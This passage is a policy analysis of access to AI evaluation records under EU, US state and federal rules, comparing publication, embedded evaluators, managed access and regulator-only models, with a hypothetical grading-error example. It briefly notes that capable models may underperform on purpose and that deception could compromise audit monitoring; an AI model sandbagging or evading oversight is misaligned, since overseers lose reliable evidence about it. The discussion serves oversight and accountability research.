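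The Code ties "appropriate" access to the risk and the method of evaluation, but evaluators and developers can disagree about what that requires. An evaluator studying deception could argue that she needs every transcript from the developer's own deception tests, while the developer could reply that her method only requires access to the model. The Code doesn't specify who settles such a disagreement, so in practice the developer decides unless the AI Office intervenes.

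After release, signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to their most capable models, including any available reasoning traces and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not endangering public safety. A developer's disclosure policy should not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

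This is the most useful provision for academics in any of these instruments. It comes close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, at least for researchers whom a developer accepts. OpenAI's sample contract restricts publication more, but it covers unreleased models, while the promise in the Code covers models on the market. The provision gives researchers a model to test but not the developer's records of its own tests. An "adequate number" of evaluators could also be small.

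### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessments of that risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

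SB 53 does not specify how detailed a summary must be. For the RNA test that Anthropic ran on Opus 5, a sentence comparing the model with human experts might be enough. Anthropic published more than that, but the law would not have required it to publish the transcripts or the prediction for each sequence.

If a developer redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. These requirements apply only to material removed from the document, so they do not cover transcripts that were never in it.

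Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. A researcher who suspected that a company had misreported a test could complain to the attorney general, but would not have the records that would prove it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The state then rewrote the Act along the lines of California's SB 53 and seems to have dropped this requirement. The original version would not have entitled academics to the records, but they would have existed for a regulator or court to use, or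 for a later law to cover.

Two Californian bills focused instead on the people who check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The certifiers' plans would have determined much of what developers had to show them. AB 1405, which the state Assembly passed that year, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. Neither bill would have given researchers access to the underlying records. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (July 2026) still described Illinois's audit requirement as having no counterpart in California or New York.

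### Annual audits in Illinois

SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. It closely follows the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) but also requires an annual audit by an independent third party.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date for audits as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and assesses its internal controls. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, which also go to the state's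 emergency agency and attorney general.

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, and is not an independent evaluation of the model. If a developer promised in its framework to run ten tests before release, an auditor could properly confirm that it ran them even if half the tests had broken graders. She would be more likely to find such faults if she read transcripts, but she may not need to read them if she only has to establish that the tests took place.

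An auditor with access to internal records could still find tests that a developer ran but did not report by comparing the tests listed in a system card with the company's logs. Whether she does will depend on how she and the developer interpret the audit's scope, at least until the state issues guidance.

A developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can bring a case, so a researcher who thought a published report was too heavily redacted could not sue the developer under the Act. According to LegiScan's summary, SB 315 also exempts certain information from the state's freedom of information law.

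### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed rules on access to records are in a bill that Congress has not passed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create two kinds of outside check, depending on a developer's size over the previous three years.

A large developer, meaning one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework. This federal requirement would cover some companies that Illinois's audit requirement does not, such as a start-up with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending.

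The bill would also require a very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough and report at least every six months. The developer would choose the organisation itself, which it could not do under a similar scheme proposed by Kalkar and colleagues.

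#### What auditors could see

Both kinds of reviewer could demand access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work. For an annual audit, the developer could require the auditor to read documents on site and could restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor could then be unable to check details of its report after leaving, as METR was after it left OpenAI's offices.

Verification organisations would get somewhat better terms. Developers would have to keep their security rules no broader than needed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the organisation would have to describe any material limit on its access. The organisation would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for softer wording before the government saw the report, unless the organisation had shown the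 developer an earlier draft.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department could order a further assessment to reproduce or validate a finding. This would partly remedy the lack of second opinions in AI evaluation, but the bill does not require a different organisation to carry out the further assessment.

The bill would require verification organisations and developers to keep each assessment and its supporting materials for at least five years. It doesn't define supporting materials. If a developer had 1,000 transcripts and the organisation relied on 50, the duty would presumably cover the 50. The developer might be free to delete the other 950, including any that contradicted the finding.

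The standard these organisations would apply is also vague. They would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent organisations could read the same transcripts and disagree because one expected the model to speed up medical research more than the other.

#### Independence and redactions

A developer could pay its auditor but could not make the payment depend on the result. Neither could have a financial interest in the other. The bill does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether this would rule out Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The Commerce Department would write separate rules on conflicts of interest and funding for verification organisations.

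Developers would publish redacted versions of both kinds of report within 30 days and explain the redactions. If federal officials or participating state attorneys general considered a redaction in a verification report too broad, they could ask the Commerce Department to review it, and the department would have 30 days to decide. Researchers could not request a review themselves and would have to persuade an official to do so.

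The bill's rules for annual audits seem inconsistent. One provision lets the responsible Commerce official see only a redacted audit report, but another requires a developer that redacts any publication to send that official a complete copy. Congress would need to fix this, since an official with only the redacted text cannot judge whether the redactions are reasonable.

The bill would also exempt verification reports and their supporting materials held by the government from the federal Freedom of Information Act. Turner and colleagues used that Act to get many of the FDA reviews for their antidepressant study. A researcher attempting a similar study of AI would have only the redacted reports.

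#### The bill's status in December 2026

The House referred H.R. 9925 to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have prevented states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this restriction targeted.

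Trahan changed course on 19 November, releasing a summary of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois could probably keep its audits under that version, but someone would have to decide which of two different audit rules was more protective.

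*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on this subject. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may help Trahan, but the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

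Other proposals in Congress also favour officials and approved testers. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a bill introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the National Security Agency their models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would require access for qualified testers and auditors (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). As MeriTalk describes them, neither proposal gives other researchers a right of access.

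### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is not legally enforceable. A promise to hire an auditor does not specify which records the auditor will see, how long the company will keep them or whether anyone will publish the findings. A company could fulfil the promise with an arrangement as broad as METR's at Anthropic or with a short review of its policies.

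Agreements with government institutes deal mainly with access to models. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not set out any duty to share the companies' own test records or publish results. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. According to MeriTalk, the order expressly rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing.

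The UK AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation, because it has no statutory power to demand a model or its records. It has tested several of the most capable models before release, so voluntary access can work. But a developer could legally decline to provide its next model, or provide it without the transcripts of its own tests.

### Asking a government for its copy

A researcher who can't get records from a developer could ask a public body that holds them. Cochrane's reviewers obtained thousands of pages on Tamiflu from the European Medicines Agency this way. American law makes this difficult for AI records. California's public records law doesn't apply to developers' incident reports or their summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the federal Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Britain's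 Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for information given in confidence and for commercial interests, both of which would probably cover much of what developers share with the AI Security Institute.

Researchers may have a better chance in the EU, where a 2001 regulation lets any EU citizen or resident request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission can refuse if releasing a document would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In 2020, the EU's highest court upheld the release of a drug company's study report under this regulation and rejected the idea that such reports are confidential by default.

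A researcher could cite that ruling in a request for the test samples that developers send to the AI Office. The Commission might answer that the AI Act's confidentiality rule is stricter, or that the samples would help someone build a weapon. Even if she won, she might receive only five transcripts from each evaluation, because the Commission can release only what developers sent it.

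## How much data each group should receive

Neither the law nor the industry has settled who should see the records of AI tests. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Most proposals take one of four positions:

- Developers publish nearly all evaluation data by default.
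- A few evaluators get deep access, and the public gets their conclusions.
- An independent body gives qualified applicants managed access.
- Developers and regulators decide what to disclose.

People can support both vetted access and deep access. Markus Anderljung, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager helped write an early proposal for vetted access in 2023 and a detailed plan for deep access in January 2026.

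### Publishing nearly everything

The main argument for publishing evaluation data is that nobody can predict who will spot a fault. Kapoor and colleagues released all their agent logs for this reason, and Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score. Anthropic and OpenAI publish far less about their internal tests.

Uninvited readers can do useful work with only a system card. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's judgement that this model could not replace the experts needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic but pointed out that the judgement relied mostly on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons.

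They also doubted that the RNA test had brought out the model's full ability. People had two to three hours for the task, and the reviewers valued a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. The model's million tokens would have cost $50. On those figures the human time cost six to 15 times as much, although the model also had a graphics processor. (The reviewers' own estimate was two to ten times.)

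The reviewers couldn't tell whether a larger token budget would have raised the score. Transcripts might have helped, for instance by showing whether the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens. The reviewers asked Anthropic to show how the score changed with the budget or to justify the limit. Beyond that, they wanted a third party to see all the non-public data behind the decision, rather than for Anthropic to publish it.

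That request points to the weakness of this position, which assumes that publication does little harm, an assumption that is clearly wrong for transcripts containing hazardous biology. Supporters can reply that they propose only a default, so a developer could still withhold a record if it gave a specific reason. This answer works well for test settings, lists of tests and item-level results with numbered questions, which rarely contain anything hazardous. It doesn't help much with transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, which are often the most relevant records when a developer decides whether to release a model.

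### Deep access for a few evaluators

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the argument. But it is right about the timing, since an unreleased model ran most of the agents in the attack.

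*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for deep access. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work from such audits, and not every contributor endorses every claim.

They argue that public transparency alone can't justify trust in the most capable systems, because companies have good reasons to keep many safety details secret and interpreting those details takes expertise. They also expect public information to become less useful, because companies may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or selected customers, and may publish less about their safeguards to avoid helping attackers. More capable models may also underperform on purpose, which would make their public behaviour a poor guide to what they can do.

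Even complete records of one system can mislead. A company's public chatbot might have excellent safeguards while an internal version with more tools has few. An auditor who read every transcript from the chatbot's tests and judged the whole company by them would make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much an auditor can verify without relying on the company's word:

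| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with reasoning traces and the option to switch off filters; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; anything the company conceals |
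| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to models' internal workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | Selective reporting; differences between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
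| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections, with several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They did not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet, but thought both might become so in 2027 with enough investment.

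For evaluation data, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. At AAL-1, the auditor runs her own tests and mostly accepts the company's account of the tests it ran. At AAL-2, she also reads samples of the company's logs and repeats some of its evaluations, so she might discover that the company reported only its best results. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's current access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2.

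If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can. They also want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions change. An audit could become misleading within days if the company gives its model a new tool or loosens a filter.

### Why a few evaluators are not enough

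In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of internal documents, and fears that some important ones will go unread.

More readers can help when members of a small group are likely to miss the same faults. Suppose six embedded evaluators each have a 40% chance of noticing a certain fault, and fifty outsiders with edited records each have a 2% chance. If everyone searches independently, the chance that at least one person finds it is 1 − 0.6<sup>6</sup>, or about 95%, for the evaluators and 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%, for the outsiders. But colleagues who share an office and a list of priorities don't search independently.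 All six may fail to look in the right place, and then only the outsiders could find the fault.

The few evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the 2023 proposal for vetted access, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Supporters of deep access can point out that METR publicly said that Anthropic had understated how fast its AI research was accelerating. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tries to mark where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want a larger pool of accredited auditors, who would document their work well enough for another auditor to reproduce it. But the second auditor would also need privileged access, and everyone else would still have to decide whom to trust, as readers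 of METR's redacted report on Anthropic do.

A company can give six people deep access and still publish item-level results for everyone else, so the need for embedded evaluators is not a good reason to withhold low-risk data.

### Managed access through an independent body

In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), Anderljung, Smith and colleagues propose that governments require developers to give vetted outsiders access to their models. A third party could run the interface researchers use. Several teams would compete to find dangerous behaviour in the same model, ideally with higher pay for those that succeed. Anderljung and colleagues warn that whoever controls access can effectively veto the research, so the developer should give up some of that control.

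Their proposal mainly concerns access to models. Applied to stored evaluation data, it would look much like YODA's system for clinical trials, and it might be too slow. YODA's target times add up to about two months, not counting the time to sign a contract. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, so a researcher who asked for Opus 5's records on its release day might have received them just as Opus 5.5 came out.

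An independent body could save time by approving researchers in advance and then checking only each new request. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on common access tiers, which would also help. Late results can still be valuable because developers reuse their tests. Anthropic introduced the RNA task in May for Claude Opus 4.8 and was still using it for Mythos 5.1, so a grading fault found in August could have affected its judgement of the later model.

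The body would also need a say in which data researchers could request, since CSDR's independent panel can't stop drug companies from refusing access to unlisted trials.

Security is harder to solve, because every additional institution that holds the data is another target. METR, whose precautions are stricter than many universities', disclosed two notable security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. If researchers had to work in a secure computing environment, they wouldn't need their own copies, but someone would have to pay for it.

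### Leaving disclosure to developers and regulators

*Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the Forum's member developers plenty of discretion. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

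The best argument for this position is that governments can handle information that would be dangerous to make public. Anderljung and colleagues note that only a few government bodies may have the expertise to judge some biological risks. Governments can also publish useful results. In 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes each tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a detailed joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards.

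The position also assumes that regulators will see enough to catch a developer's mistakes, and at present they probably won't. The EU's Code of Practice guarantees the AI Office only five random samples per evaluation unless it asks for more, and the UK institute can't demand anything. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments from access for independent evaluators and for cybersecurity researchers, so a government's privileged access to a model doesn't meet the other groups' needs.

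A recent disclosure by Anthropic shows what developers can do alone, and where an outside check would help. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

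Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since outsiders would have been unlikely to discover it. But its own model and staff did the checking. Most of the conversations were short, so an outside biologist could probably reread those 92 transcripts in a few days. She would also need a sample of the unflagged ones to see what the model had missed.

Defenders of this position could accept the criticism and ask for stronger regulators with the right to see everything. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and propose that private auditors do most of the work under public oversight. But a government institute is one of the safest recipients for the most hazardous records.

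### How far the comparison with clinical trials holds

CNBC reports that critics liken AI self-regulation to letting drug companies sell medicines without regulatory clearance. The comparison is fair regarding the sponsor's control over testing, but AI developers have even more control, because drug trials need doctors and patients who know the trial is taking place. An AI developer can run a test overnight without any outsider knowing.

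Selective reporting is easier in AI evaluation than in drug trials. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a list of them, but outsiders have no such list of AI tests. Registration is therefore at least as valuable in AI as in medicine. It is also easier to evade, because a developer can run a test privately before registering it, while few companies could afford to do the same with a 400-patient trial.

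The comparison is weaker in four respects, and each affects what AI developers should disclose.

AI evaluators need to keep some test questions private for as long as they use the test, whereas the sponsor of a clinical trial can publish the full protocol without spoiling the next trial.

The Tamiflu reports were still useful after a four-year campaign to obtain them because doctors were still prescribing the drug. Developers replace AI models within months, so the Institute of Medicine's 18-month deadline for sharing trial data would be far too long for a decision about a current model. It would be more reasonable for research on whether the tests are any good.

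**Rivals.** A patent usually stops competitors from copying a new drug, even after they have read its trial results. AI companies keep many training methods as trade secrets, which lose their protection once they become public. Faster progress by rivals could also be dangerous, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's report. These are reasons to protect records that reveal how a company trained its model, but most test scores don't reveal that.

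The FDA routinely receives patient-level data from clinical trials, but no regulator routinely receives the full records of AI tests. Access for outsiders therefore matters more in AI than in medicine, because an independent researcher may be the first person outside the company and its partners to look at the data. An academic who reanalyses a clinical trial is often reviewing data that others have already examined.

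AI evaluations also have an advantage over drug trials, because evaluators can often run them again. If a model succeeds in two of eight attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 3% to 65%. If it then succeeds in 25 of 100 new attempts, the interval narrows to between 17% and 35%. A hundred more attempts might take a day, while a drug trial that size could take years. An outsider who wants to know how often a model does something may therefore learn more from a rerun than from the original transcripts, but she still needs the exact model version, settings and grader.

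### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests whether its new model could help people with basic laboratory training produce a dangerous virus. It gives a helpful-only version of the model 20 practical tasks, with ten attempts at each. The developer has decided to add further safeguards if this version succeeds in at least 40% of attempts. It succeeds in 76 of 200 (38%), so the developer releases the new model without the further safeguards.

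Outside readers could clearly interpret the published results of only one type of biological test, question-and-answer benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. These benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model cards Epoch AI examined.

The allocation below borrows clauses from existing agreements and proposals. It assumes an appeals panel, independent of the developer, which doesn't yet exist.

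| Layer | Who receives it | When | Main clause | Appeal against refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, threshold and test settings | Everyone | On release | The developer may remove only hazardous details or trade secrets, and must say why | Anyone can ask the panel for a fuller version |
| List of all tests run | Everyone | On release | Each run gets a number before it starts | The panel can have an evaluator check the company's logs |
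| Item-level results | Everyone | On release | Tasks appear only as numbers | Anyone can go to the panel |
| Edited transcripts, reasoning traces and grading decisions | Approved researchers | From 30 days after release | Researchers follow an approved plan in a secure environment; the developer can comment on papers but not block them | The panel decides within 15 days, after a vetted expert reads the disputed records |
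| Results from earlier snapshots | An evaluator chosen by the panel, and a government institute; later, approved researchers | Before release; after two years for researchers | Secrecy ends after two years unless the developer justifies an extension | The panel rules on extensions |
| Unedited transcripts, tasks, answer key and grader code | The same evaluator and institute | At least 20 working days before release | The developer can redact the public report narrowly; the evaluator can disclose this | The evaluator reports any refusal and counts it against the developer's claim |

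Suppose an academic sees in the item-level results that the model failed every attempt at tasks 7 and 15 but did well on most others. She asks for the edited transcripts of those 20 attempts. The developer refuses, saying that editing can't make them safe. The panel's expert reads them and decides that removing the quantities and the names of the materials would be enough.

The academic finds that in 12 attempts the model used a valid method that wasn't in the answer key, so the grader wrongly marked them as failures. Correcting this raises the score to 88 of 200 (44%), which is above the threshold. The evaluator had the same records before release but spent its 20 days on other tasks.

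The four positions would change the allocation as follows:

| | Publish by default | Deep access for a few | Managed access | Developers and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tests and item-level results | Everyone | Evaluators; the public gets a summary | Approved researchers, if not everyone | Regulators, if they ask |
| Edited transcripts and grading decisions | Everyone | Evaluators, who may publish excerpts | Approved researchers | Regulators, if they ask |
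| Results from earlier snapshots | Everyone, perhaps after a delay | Evaluators | Approved researchers, perhaps after a delay | Regulators, if they ask |
| Unedited hazardous records | A government institute, as an exception | Evaluators with the right expertise | Applicants with security clearance | A government institute |
| Who hears an appeal | Whoever reviews the developer's exceptions | A mediator; evaluators can also publicise a refusal | The independent body | The regulator or a court |

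Under all four, the public would not see the unedited hazardous records. The disagreement is mainly about item-level results and edited transcripts, the records the academic needed.

If the developer had published both, any biologist could have found the mistake soon after release. With managed access, the academic could have found it some weeks later, if she had a reason to request those transcripts. With access limited to a few evaluators, the mistake would probably have gone unnoticed, because those evaluators had already missed it. If only the developer and the regulator had the records, someone at the regulator would have had to ask for tasks 7 and 15 to find it. A random sample of five of the 200 transcripts would have had about a 27% chance of containing at least one of the 12 wrongly graded attempts.
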